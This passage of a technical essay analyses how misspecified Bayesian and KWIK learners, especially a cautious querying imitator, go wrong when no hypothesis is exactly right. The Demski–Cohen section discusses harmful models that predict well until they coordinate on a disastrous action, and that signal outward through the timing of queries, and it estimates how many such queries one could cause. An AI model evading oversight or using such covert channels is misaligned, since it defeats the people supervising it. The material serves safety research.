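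Several later results extend Berk's theorem. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right. If two models are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) covers classes that finitely many parameters can't describe. It requires that the closest model's KL divergence be finite, that the prior put enough weight near that model, and that the class not be too complex. The first condition fails if the demonstrator sometimes does something that every model rules out. Then every model's weight drops to zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that prior weight near the closest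 model is not enough on its own.

Concentrating on the closest model is not always bad. Kleijn and van der Vaart's results imply that when a Bayesian fits a curve on the false assumption that the errors are normally distributed, the closest model can still have the right curve, which is usually what the Bayesian wanted to know. Variant A is a milder case of this. In Variant B, the closest model is right on 99% of nights but wrong on the nights when an error could do serious harm.

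*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) applies Berk's theorem to a learner that sees the outcomes an expert obtains and assumes that the expert always chooses the best action. If the expert occasionally chooses badly, the learner can still reach the truth, only more slowly, but if the expert misleads it often enough, it becomes "confidently wrong". The travel agency has a similar threshold. As long as the guest comes on fewer than 25% of nights, the 2/3 model still wins, though the allergy nights slow it down. Above 25%, the agent says "no" more often than "yes", and the 1/3 model wins.

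### What the width of the posterior measures

With a continuous range of models, the posterior narrows instead of discarding rivals one at a time, and its width is the usual measure of the learner's remaining uncertainty. When the model class contains the truth and is well behaved, a region with 95% of the posterior weight contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated experiments. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that this match can fail badly when the truth lies outside the class, even if the region only has to contain the closest model.

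Their example is a learner who estimates an average and assumes that individual observations have a variance of 1, when the true variance is σ². After n observations, the learner's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n to either side of the estimate, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the interval contains the right value only about 49% of the time. If σ is well below 1, the interval almost always contains the right value but is wider than necessary. In both cases the interval is centred correctly, and its width shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate, however far the closest model is from the truth. A disagreement trigger relies on this spread among plausible models.

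### When the learner's questions shape its data

In both variants, the imitator's probability of querying doesn't depend on the night. Until the queries stop, its data are therefore a fair sample of the agent's behaviour, and Berk's theorem describes the drift. A more realistic imitator would have models that agree in some situations and disagree in others, and it would query mostly where they disagree. Esponda and Pouzo cover the case where the data depend on the learner's own actions. If the frequencies of those actions settle, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth on the data those frequencies produce. Changing where the imitator queries can therefore change which model is closest.

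Tang and colleagues point out that a misspecified model then causes errors in two ways, because the learner uses it both to interpret the data and to choose which data to collect. Their bound on a learner's average squared error is an expression that grows with the degree of misspecification, multiplied by the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurs in the training data. If the imitator never queries on some kind of night, this ratio is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error. In Variant B the ratio is 1 until the queries stop, so the imitator goes wrong there even though its sample is representative. If its models had also agreed with one another on allergy nights, it would not have queried on those nights at all, and the agent would never have had the chance to refuse.

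## Demski and Cohen on whether a good model stays in contention

In both variants of the travel agency, one wrong model was closer to the agent than the other, and the data steadily favoured it. The lead can also alternate between wrong models. In 2021 Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded World-Models*, and Michael Cohen, who had recently announced the imitator's guarantees, argued in writing over whether a good model would stay in the top set when the lead alternates like this.

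Demski and Cohen both had in mind the kind of harmful model that Christiano described, which predicts well until one false prediction could do great damage. Under the minimum rule, one harmless and accurate model in the top set is enough to block such models. If every harmless and accurate model has dropped out, the remaining models can all predict the same disastrous action, and the imitator then takes it without querying the demonstrator.

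### Sally, flowers and butter

Under Cohen's theorem, the true model has a high probability of staying in the top set forever. He thought that if no model was true, one could talk about the best harmless model instead. Demski asked why there should be a single best model, since realizability, the assumption that one of the models is true, was what had guaranteed one. Without that assumption, two models can keep overtaking each other forever, and the gap between them can grow without limit. A harmless and roughly correct model might therefore fall out of the top set, however many models the set admits.

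His example is an imitator that learns to predict a woman called Sally. She has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and other small matters, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. After a while the top 100 models all predict her well in ordinary situations, and each happens to be right about one of her quirks, a harmless model about flowers and a harmful one about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life. The harmless model makes a run of bad predictions and, even if it learns quickly, loses too much weight to stay in the top 100. If the top 100 are then all harmful, they can coordinate on a wrong action.

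One of Cohen's three replies was that a realistic imitator runs for a finite time, so some model is best at the end. That model's weight can't have fallen very far along the way, because a model with a vanishingly small weight rarely recovers. α only has to be small enough to keep the model in contention when its weight is lowest. Cohen conceded that if the imitator ran forever with a finite class of models that didn't include the true one, the ranking could oscillate forever, but he doubted that intelligent systems would do this in practice.

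He also denied that the example favoured harmful models. If no realistic model covers everything about Sally, harmful models have the same gaps as harmless ones. There should be a harmless and a harmful model that cover butter but not flowers, and another such pair that cover flowers but not butter. The outcome then depends on the relative weight of harmless and harmful models, as it did under realizability.

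Demski said that this way of thinking about the problem was new to him and that he wasn't yet sure what he thought. He asked Cohen to spell the argument out, but the exchange ended before Cohen did. In a simple case, the argument can be completed without assuming that any model is true. Suppose each harmful model has a harmless twin that makes the same predictions until the harmful one misbehaves, and that the twin has a thousandth of its prior weight. When butter takes over Sally's life, both butter models gain by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 1,000 to 1. The same is true of every other pair, so whichever harmful model leads, its twin has a thousandth of its weight, and a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴ easily admits the twin.

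The argument does require the twins to be in the class. Cohen granted that a search that uses little compute might miss some of them, such as the harmless version of the model that has information about Sally's allergy to flowers, and he had no method for preventing this. The argument also covers only harmful models. If a model has no information about Sally's allergy, its twin has none either, and both will make the same honest mistake. Both models in Variant B were harmless in this sense, and the imitator still recommended dangerous food.

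### New models from old ones

Cohen also replied that a generally intelligent learner can form new hypotheses over time. If one model explains Sally's relationship to butter and another explains her relationship to flowers, the learner can easily build a third that combines them. He therefore doubted that a fixed, finite class of models was a good guide to capable systems.

The reply is stronger than it looks, because a new model can help without overtaking the old one. In Variant B, suppose the imitator has stopped asking and only then thinks of a model under which the agent says no on allergy nights and otherwise says yes 2/3 of the time. It can score this model on the answers already recorded. Each recorded refusal on an allergy night triples the new model's odds relative to the old one, and all other answers leave them unchanged. Even with no such refusal on record, the new model enters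 the top set if its prior weight is more than about 10⁻¹⁴ times the old model's. From then on, the imitator never says yes on its own on an allergy night, and it queries on two out of three such nights.

But something has to prompt the learner to think of the new model, and nothing in its record will do that if it never queried the demonstrator on a night when a guest had an allergy. If the request doesn't mention the guest, no combination of the old models will help.

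### What else they conceded

Demski doubted that Cohen's setting avoided the realizability problem even in theory, since the computer affects the person it imitates. Cohen replied that he had never claimed to solve the problem. He had studied a "fair" demonstrator, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the computer's operation, and he thought that in practice the computer would not be one of the main influences on her.

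By the end, Demski's main worry was that harmful models influence when the imitator queries the demonstrator, which gives them a way to send signals to the outside world. Cohen replied that a harmful model can determine the timing of one query, after which its false prediction removes it from the posterior. He estimated that this timing carries about 20 bits of information and thought it very unlikely to be dangerous. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel.

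Cohen's count is right for a demonstrator who never chooses at random. The travel agent does, so one false prediction does little to remove a model from the top set. Suppose a harmful model starts with the same weight as the true one and agrees with it except at chosen moments, when it gives a probability of 1/3 to an answer that the agent gives 2/3 of the time. Each such moment leads to a query with probability 1/3, and the model stays in the top set for about 141 answers. It could therefore cause about 141 well-timed queries instead of one.

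### A tie between two wrong models

Neither Demski nor Cohen worked through a numerical example, so this one uses the travel agency. Suppose the agent says yes to unfamiliar specialties exactly half the time. The 1/3 model and the 2/3 model then each have a KL divergence from her of 0.059 per answer, so Berk's theorem favours neither. One model's lead over the other goes up or down by one with each answer, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count first reaches 47 in either direction after an average of 47², or 2,209, tosses, with a standard deviation of about 1,800.

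What happens next depends on which answers the learner sees. If it sees every choice the agent makes, one model leaves the top set at a lead of 47, but the lead eventually returns to zero and then reaches 47 in the other direction. This repeats for ever, as Demski said it could, and the swings get longer. After a million answers, the chance that both models are in the top set is about 4%. Dai and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that always takes the same action and whose data favour neither of two models. At any late time, its weight on one of them is almost certainly near 0 or near 1, with a probability of one half for each.

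A learner that sees only queried answers stops at the first lead of 47 and keeps whichever model was ahead. Since it queries on a third of its decisions, this takes about 6,600 decisions on average. From then on it says yes either a third or two thirds of the time, whereas the agent would say yes half the time. If one of two tied models were harmful, it would have an even chance of being the only one left. This imitator's oscillation ends at the first large swing, rather than continuing endlessly as Demski feared.

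The tie also shows how many queries Cohen's finite-life argument requires. For the learner that sees every answer, the table gives the chance that the model ahead at the end of the learner's life had dropped out of the top set at some earlier point, and the cutoff that would reduce this chance to 5%. The last column gives the average number of answers an imitator with that cutoff would need before it stopped querying.

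| Answers in a lifetime | Chance that the final leader had dropped out, with α = 10⁻¹⁴ | Cutoff for a 5% chance | Answers before queries stop at that cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,209 | 5% | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 10⁻³⁰ | 9,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 10⁻²⁹⁵ | 960,000 |

Cohen is right that the final leader's weight has a lowest point, and that some α is small enough to keep that model in contention there. But when models are tied, the lowest point drops further the longer the imitator runs, and an α small enough to allow for this makes the imitator keep asking the demonstrator for nearly the whole run. To choose α, the designers must also know in advance how long the imitator will run.

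An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie has much the same effect. If the agent says yes 51% of the time, the 2/3 model is slightly closer to her, and a learner that sees every answer eventually settles on it. But the querying imitator stops asking after about 1,730 answers on average, and in 13% of runs it keeps the 1/3 model.

A combined model resolves the tie, as Cohen suggested. The average of the two models predicts yes half the time, which is exactly right. Suppose the imitator considers this average only after it has stopped asking, with a record of 2,209 answers and a lead of 47. That record favors the average over the surviving model by about 10⁴⁹ to 1, so the imitator needs no more data.

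### When the learner's choices decide which model is closest

So far the mix of answers has been the same whichever model was ahead. Economists have studied what happens when a learner with wrong models generates its own data. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a resting point for such a learner. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, restate the definition in order to apply it to AI systems. Let π(a) be how often the learner takes action a, Q(·|a) the true distribution of what it then observes, and Q_θ(·|a) the distribution that model θ predicts. The closest models are those that minimise

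Σ π(a) KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)), summed over the actions a.

An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if, when the learner always takes it, it looks best under some belief about which of the closest models is right. The learner then has no reason to change its action or, given its data, its belief.

Learners that never settle need a weaker notion, rationalizability. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is best under some belief that fits data from a mixture of actions in the set. An action is *rationalizable* if it belongs to such a set. One can find these actions by starting with every action and repeatedly removing those that are not best under any belief learnable from the remaining ones. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem by Esponda and Pouzo that, under certain conditions, every action a Bayesian learner keeps returning to is rationalizable.

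The part about closest models applies to the imitator because its queries determine its data, but the part about best actions doesn't apply directly because the imitator does not maximise a reward. For a yes/no question, the imitator queries with probability equal to the highest probability of "yes" that any model in the top set assigns, minus the lowest. It therefore collects most of its data where its models differ most.

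This can change which model wins. Suppose half of the agent's bookings are family dinners and half are business dinners, and each request states which kind it is. She recommends unfamiliar specialties for 0.1% of the family dinners and 60% of the business dinners. The imitator has two models.

| | Agent | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for family dinners | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
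| Yes for business dinners | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| KL divergence over all dinners | – | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| KL divergence over queried dinners | – | 0.128 | 0.087 |

The cautious model is closer to the agent over all dinners, and a learner that saw every answer would almost always settle on it. But the models differ by 40 percentage points on business dinners and by about 20 on family dinners, so two thirds of the imitator's queries concern business dinners, where the bold model is better. After about 780 answers on average, the bold model is usually the only one left. The imitator then recommends unfamiliar specialties for one family dinner in five, about 200 times as often as the agent would.

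In Variant B, the imitator's sample was fair and its models were the only problem. Here, the class contains a model that would have been safe for family dinners, but the imitator eliminates that model because of the way it asks the demonstrator.

Once the imitator stops querying the demonstrator, the equilibrium concept no longer rules out any model. An imitator that always acts alone observes no answers, so every model fits its new data equally well. Any model it might be left with, including the worst in the class, is then a resting point. Predicting which model that will be requires following the process that led there.

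### A complete classification for two models

Dai and colleagues study that process for a decision maker who acts on a model drawn at random from the posterior, and they classify every possible outcome with two models. In one example, a firm is learning the demand for its product. The firm is wrong about how strongly customers react to price, and it has two models of the market's size.

Suppose the imitator has two models, which start with equal weights. One predicts sales of 8 minus the price and recommends a price of 4. The other predicts sales of 12 minus the price and recommends a price of 6. Actual sales vary around their average with a variance of 1. Each of four possible demand curves leads to a different result.

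| True average sales at price p | Sales at prices 4 and 6 | Long-run result | Average revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 − 0.5p | 7 and 6 | Settles on 6, the better price | 0 |
| 13.5 − 1.5p | 7.5 and 4.5 | Settles on 6, the worse price | 3 |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 5.5 and 4.5 | Settles on 4 or 6, with even chances | 5 or 0 |
| 15 − 2p | 7 and 3 | Never settles, and charges each price half the time | 5 |

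In the first two rows the data favour the second model at both prices. In the third row each price produces data that favour the model recommending it, so which price lasts depends on early luck. Dai and colleagues show that both outcomes are Berk-Nash equilibria. In the fourth row each price produces data that favour the other model. The second model recommends a price of 6, which sells 3 units, closer to the first model's prediction of 2 than to the second model's 6. The first model recommends a price of 4, which sells 7 units, closer to the second model's prediction of 8.

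The fourth row supports Demski because neither model ever becomes permanently best, even though there is no tie and the customers never change. With more models, endless switching among all of them may be rare. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the data's relative support for M models were random and symmetric, the balance needed for such switching would exist with probability 2^(1−M), or 1 in 512 for ten models. Otherwise, some models drop out, but the learner may keep switching among the rest.

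The querying imitator cannot behave as in the fourth row if it has two models and its actions don't affect which requests arrive. Its query probabilities depend on which models are in the top set, not on their weights, so it keeps receiving the same kind of data until one model drops out, and then it receives no more. With three or more models, each departure changes where the imitator asks, and the new answers may bring a model back, so some switching is possible as long as two models that disagree remain. The second and third rows apply more directly. The imitator can settle on a model that gives bad advice, and when the evidence is nearly balanced, early luck can determine which model it keeps.

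### When the answers themselves mislead

All of these results assume that the data come from the right source, however they were selected. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also consider an expert who deliberately misleads the learner. A share c of the outcomes the learner sees comes from a distribution R, which makes it believe in a world where the recommended action is actually the worst one in the real world. The rest come from P, the distribution the best action produces.

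They give no number for the threshold beyond which the learner becomes confidently wrong, since it depends on P and R. Setting the two worlds equally far from the mixture gives

c = KL(P‖R) / [KL(P‖R) + KL(R‖P)],

provided no third world fits the mixture better. If P yields a success 90% of the time and R 50% of the time, the threshold is 42%. If P and R are mirror images, such as 2/3 and 1/3, it is exactly one half.

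In their simulations, the learner had 500 candidate worlds. When few of the expert's outcomes were genuine, a learner that trusted an adversarial expert did worse than one with no expert data. When most were genuine, the trusting learner still found the right world. They also tested an expert who chose the best action half the time and a random one otherwise, in a setting where an honest expert's outcomes would have been very informative. A learner that assumed the expert was perfect kept making poor choices. Another learner, which estimated the expert's habits along with the state of the world, came to rely on its own results instead.

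The threshold also applies to an imitator, but the relevant share is that of misleading answers among those it receives. Suppose an assistant stands in for the travel agent at every business dinner, handling half of the bookings but supplying two thirds of the answers. If her answers are misleading, the relevant share is two thirds. The remedy is harder to apply to an imitator. The learner in the simulations could check the expert against rewards it had earned itself, but an imitator has only the demonstrator's choices to show what the right action was.

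### Choosing questions with a wrong model

An imitator that asks where its models disagree is doing a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses its own data. For a learner that predicts a number, Tang and colleagues split the average squared error into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the closest model and f̂ what the learner actually ends up with. Then

average (f̂ − f*)² = average (f̄ − f*)² + average (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

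The first part is the error from having the wrong class, and no data can reduce it. The second is the error from missing the closest model. The third can be negative. If the closest model's prediction is 3 too high and the learner's is 1 lower than that, the learner's squared error is 9 + 1 − 6 = 4, less than the closest model's 9. A learner with a wrong class can therefore have a smaller error when the data keep it away from the closest model.

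Tang and colleagues use this to design a rule for choosing data that gives priority to inputs that are informative, representative of where the learner will be used, and likely to make the third part negative. When they fitted a straight line to noisy data from the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², the line predicted better with data chosen by this rule than with data chosen at random or by a standard rule that considers only how informative the inputs are. The new rule also did best in two other tests, one on locating the sources of a signal and one on the timing of blood samples. In both, the data it chose were the least representative, so a representative sample is not always best for a learner with a wrong class.

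The imitator's trigger does not make its sample representative or make its errors tend to cancel out. In the dinner example, family dinners are 50% of the bookings but 33% of the answers, and that modest imbalance was enough to reverse the ranking of the two models. Tang and colleagues mention a known correction that gives more weight to data from under-represented situations. Usually the learner has to estimate how under-represented each situation is, but the imitator's query probabilities are already available. If it divided the log-likelihood of each answer by the probability with which it queried, an answer about a family dinner would count about twice as much as one about a business dinner, and the cautious model would usually rank higher.

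The weighted posterior would no longer follow Bayes' rule, so Cohen's theorems would not cover it even under realizability. The correction also fails in situations where the imitator never queries, because there are no answers to reweight.

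## Learners that say "I don't know" when no hypothesis is exactly right

When a demonstrator chooses partly at random, a wrong model can remain plausible after many bad predictions. Learning theorists often start with a simpler case, in which every hypothesis gives one answer for each input and a single wrong answer eliminates it. The damage from a wrong model class is easier to trace in this case, because we can work through the whole run with a few lines of arithmetic.

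Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework for learners that must either predict accurately or admit that they can't. They abbreviate it to KWIK. The learner starts with a class H of functions, one of which is the truth, and an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", which is an *abstention*. It sees the correct answer, the *label*, only when it abstains. A KWIK learner has to meet two conditions:

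- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run is within ε of the truth. One inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure.
- The number of abstentions never exceeds a limit B(ε, δ), which ideally grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

An abstention serves the same purpose as a query to the demonstrator. An adversary picks the inputs, so the conditions must hold however unrepresentative those inputs are. Li and colleagues wanted this because a learner's own behaviour often influences which inputs it receives next.

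Their opening example is a program looking for the lowest-cost of three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights 1, 2 and 0 that the program doesn't know. The program tries the middle route, which costs 13, and finds that weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit every cost it has observed. Those weights put the top route at 14, so the program takes the middle route forever, although the top route actually costs 12. The program goes wrong by picking one of several hypotheses that fit its data. A KWIK learner would recognize that the data don't yet determine the top route's cost, and would try that route.

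### The elimination algorithm

For a class of N hypotheses and answers without noise, the learner can proceed as follows.

1. It collects the predictions of all remaining hypotheses for the current input.
2. If they agree, it makes that prediction.
3. If they disagree, it abstains, sees the label, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Each abstention deletes at least one of the N hypotheses, and the learner doesn't abstain when only one is left, so it abstains at most N − 1 times. If the true hypothesis is in the class, no label contradicts it, so it is never deleted and any prediction the remaining hypotheses agree on is correct.

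Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to abstain at most 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for each group might need to abstain 1,024 times, once for each possible group. But memorising works without any assumption about who causes fights, as long as the same group always gives the same result.

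### Four inputs and three hypotheses

Here is the smallest useful example of what happens when the truth is not in the class.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On input 1 the hypotheses disagree, so the learner abstains, sees a 0 and deletes h3. On input 2 the remaining two disagree, so it abstains again, sees a 1 and deletes h1. It has now used its N − 1 = 2 abstentions, and only h2 is left. On input 3 it predicts 1. The true label is 0, but the learner sees the label only when it abstains, so it will repeat this error every time input 3 comes up.

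The learner would make the same error on input 3 whatever order the inputs came in, because all three hypotheses predict 1 there. The order only changes how quickly it arrives at h2. If it starts with input 4, for instance, that label eliminates the other two hypotheses.

The same thing can happen in the bar if it has two instigators. Once the labels have identified one of them, every remaining hypothesis predicts peace whenever he is absent, so the owner never finds out about the other.

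Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even if the truth is outside the hypothesis class, though they note that the predictions need not be accurate in that case. A learner whose class excludes the truth therefore stops abstaining just as promptly as one whose class contains it.

### When a label can expose a wrong class

Sometimes a label contradicts every remaining hypothesis. Suppose the office manager can accept, decline or postpone a meeting, and the program has two hypotheses left, one predicting that she will accept and the other that she will decline. The program abstains and she postpones. Her choice rules out both hypotheses, which proves that the class did not contain a correct model of her. The algorithm of Li and colleagues checks for this outcome.

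With only two possible answers, an abstention can never lead the learner to eliminate every hypothesis. The learner abstains only if its remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one survives whichever answer is right. In the four-input example, the label for input 3 would have contradicted all three hypotheses, but this is the one input on which they always agree, so the learner doesn't abstain there and doesn't see the label. A KWIK learner that answers yes/no questions by elimination therefore can't discover from its own abstentions that none of its hypotheses is exactly right.

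Numerical answers are more informative. Li and colleagues describe a learner that predicts distances from an unknown point in the plane. Each label places the point on a circle around the input. If two inputs are 3 apart and both labels are 1, the circles don't meet, so no such point exists. A slightly modified version of another of their examples shows how a second class of functions can expose a fault in the first. A learner considers straight lines and distances from a point on a line. It sees that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4, which fits exactly one line and one distance function, the distance from 4. For input 1, the line predicts 5/3 and the distance function predicts 3, so the learner abstains. A label of 3 eliminates the line, while a label of 2 would eliminate both. If the learner had considered only lines, it would have predicted 5/3 and never learned of its error. Either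 class alone needs at most two abstentions, and the two together need at most three.

It is less clear what the learner should do after such a discovery. The safest response, and probably the one a cautious designer would want, would be to abstain on everything from then on. But that would break the limit on abstentions in the definition of KWIK learning, which applies whether or not the class contains the truth. Li and colleagues list the case of a target outside the class as an open problem at the end of their paper.

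### Random answers

KWIK learning also covers noise. To estimate the probability that a coin comes up heads, a learner needs

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

tosses, during which it abstains. For the travel agent from the earlier examples, an estimate of her rate of yes answers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 answers. The Bayesian imitator in Variant B stopped after about 147.

The extra answers give an accurate estimate of the agent's overall rate of 66%, which is the wrong quantity, so this learner is just as dangerous on allergy nights. Li and colleagues also describe a method that splits the inputs into groups and learns each group separately. If the designers put allergy nights in their own group, the learner leaves all of them to the agent until it has 877 answers for that group (slightly more than 738, because the two groups share the allowed risk of failure). Allergy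 nights make up 1% of nights, so this takes about 88,000 decisions. The method is safe here but very slow, and it works only because someone already suspected that the guest matters.

### Agnostic KWIK learning

In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call the need for an exact hypothesis a major limitation of the KWIK framework. Their agnostic version allows the hypothesis class to have a nonzero approximation error. They report that learning under it can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

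A learner whose hypotheses are all slightly wrong can't be exactly right, so it must be allowed some error beyond ε. A direct extension of the elimination algorithm shows how much it needs. For each hypothesis, take the largest gap between its prediction and the truth over all inputs, and let D be the smallest of these gaps. The learner needs to know D or an upper bound on it. It deletes a hypothesis only if the label is more than D away from that hypothesis's prediction. If the remaining predictions span no more than 2D, the learner predicts their midpoint. Otherwise, it abstains.

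Suppose the program predicts how many minutes the manager will give a meeting, and one of its hypotheses is always within 5 minutes of the truth. If the remaining hypotheses' predictions range from 30 to 38, the program predicts 34. The good hypothesis is at most 4 minutes from that prediction and at most 5 from the truth, so the program's error is at most 9. In general, if the good hypothesis is always within D of the truth, the error is at most 2D. If the predictions range from 30 to 42, the program abstains. It then sees the true time and deletes at least one hypothesis, because no number is within 5 of both 30 and 42. The program therefore still abstains at most N − 1 times.

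No learner can guarantee an error below 2D without risking endless abstentions. Suppose D is 5 minutes, one hypothesis always predicts 30 minutes, another always predicts 40, and the manager keeps giving 35. Both hypotheses stay within 5 minutes of her answers, so neither can be ruled out. Her next answer could then be anything from 25 to 45, and no prediction is certain to be less than 10 minutes off.

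In this example the wrong class reduces accuracy but causes no extra abstentions. An infinite class can do both. Suppose the truth stays within D = 0.01 of a straight line through the origin, with an unknown slope between −1 and 1 and inputs between 0 and 1. If D were zero, one label at any nonzero input would reveal the slope. With D = 0.01 and an allowed error of 0.03, an adversary can force six abstentions. It starts with an input just above 0.02, makes each input slightly more than twice the last, and gives the label 0 every time. A label of 0 at input x shows only that the slope is between −0.01/x and 0.01/x, which isn't precise enough to guarantee an error within 0.03 at an input more than twice as large. If the slope has no known bound, the adversary can start as close to zero as it likes, so no limit on abstentions is possible. Allowing a larger error, say a hundred times D, doesn't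 change this, because the adversary can space its inputs further apart.

A tolerance based on the largest gap is useful when the class is slightly wrong everywhere. In Variant A, where the agent says yes 60% of the time, the 2/3 model is off by 7 percentage points and the tolerance is 13. In Variant B, the model whose largest gap is smallest is the 1/3 model, which is off by 33 points on both ordinary nights and allergy nights. The tolerance is then 67 points, exactly enough to let a learner say yes on two allergy nights in three, which is the behaviour that makes Variant B dangerous. With definite yes/no answers the tolerance is useless, because any hypothesis that is ever wrong is wrong by the maximum amount.

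### What follows for reinforcement learning

Both KWIK papers are mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. An agent can do this by learning a model of its environment and planning with it. Li and colleagues took their idea from algorithms such as Rmax, which separate the situations the agent has learned accurately from those it hasn't. The agent assumes that unknown situations are rewarding, so it explores them. A limit on abstentions therefore limits how long the agent can explore before its behaviour is close to the best possible.

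Szita and Szepesvári prove that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm when there is approximation error, though the agent has to explore more if the model learner abstains more often. An imitator that abstains hands the choice to a person, whereas a reinforcement learner tries the unknown action itself, which is unsafe if the action might poison a guest.

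*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also doesn't assume that the real system is in the model class, but its learner never abstains. The learner repeatedly retrains its model using a no-regret method, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. The resulting policy is near-optimal if some model in the class has low training error and the learner has a good exploration distribution, meaning data from the situations that matter. A model like the one in Variant B could still have low training error.

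### Trading mistakes for abstentions

Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to abstain many times even when one of its hypotheses is exactly right. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, consider a class in which each hypothesis is yes on exactly one input and no on the rest. With a million inputs, a KWIK learner may have to abstain 999,999 times before it can identify the yes input. A learner that predicts no until it is wrong makes only one mistake, which identifies that input.

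They therefore allow the learner k mistakes. For k = 1 and N hypotheses, the learner goes with the majority of the remaining hypotheses if fewer than √N are in the minority, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least √N hypotheses, so there can be at most √N abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than √N hypotheses. The learner then abstains whenever these disagree, which eliminates at least one each time, so it abstains at most √N more times. For general k, the number of abstentions is at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)). Sayedi and colleagues relate this to the familiar puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have k + 1 eggs to break.

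This still assumes that one hypothesis is exactly right. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, replace that assumption with a weaker one, that some hypothesis in the class is wrong on at most l inputs. For finite classes they show that a learner can then keep its mistakes and abstentions together below

e(k + 1)N^(1/(k+1−l)),

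where e is about 2.718, provided that k is at least l. For k below l they prove a negative result: there is a class with a single hypothesis for which no learner can guarantee at most k mistakes and also a finite number of abstentions. The table gives the limits for 10,000 hypotheses.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, if one hypothesis is exactly right | Mistakes and abstentions together, if the best hypothesis is wrong on up to two inputs |
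|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | no general limit |
| 1 | 200 | no general limit |
| 2 | 64 | 81,548 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,087 |
| 5 | 27 | 163 |

The negative result can be shown with a class whose only hypothesis is "always yes", when the truth has at most l exceptions among infinitely many inputs. Whenever the learner predicts yes, the adversary makes that input an exception. Whenever the learner abstains, the adversary labels the input yes, which uses up no exceptions. If the learner is allowed only k mistakes, with k below l, it must abstain forever after making them, because the next input could always be another exception. A learner that predicts yes every time makes at most l mistakes and never abstains.

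The same dilemma arises on the allergy nights if the request doesn't mention the guest. Suppose a client wants unfamiliar specialties on all but at most ten nights, and nothing in the requests distinguishes those ten. A learner that is guaranteed to make at most nine mistakes may end up leaving every night to the agent. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that choosing randomly doesn't help, and that for some infinite classes the learner has to accept more than l mistakes. For those classes, their threshold is l + d, where d is the number of mistakes that a learner that can't abstain would need if the truth were in the class.

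Both papers also give the learner more feedback than an imitator gets. The learner sees the correct label after every step, even when it made a prediction, so it can learn from each mistake. An imitator would get this feedback only if the demonstrator reviewed every decision it made. If the learner in the example with a million inputs saw labels only when it abstained, it would keep predicting no and be wrong every time the one exceptional input came up.

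### Matching the best hypothesis

A weaker requirement is that the learner match the best hypothesis in its class instead of the truth. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) study a learner that receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and then either classifies each new input or abstains. They call the learner *pointwise-competitive* if, on every input it classifies, it gives the same answer as the hypothesis in the class with the lowest true error rate.

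Their strategy finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training examples. It then keeps every hypothesis whose training error rate is within 2σ of that one, and classifies an input only if all of these agree. The margin comes from a standard bound on how far a training error rate can be from the true one. For a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

σ = 2 √{[2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)] / m}.

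Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best hypothesis has a low true error rate, so its training error rate is probably also low enough that the learner keeps it. If it does, then whenever all the kept hypotheses agree, they agree with the best one.

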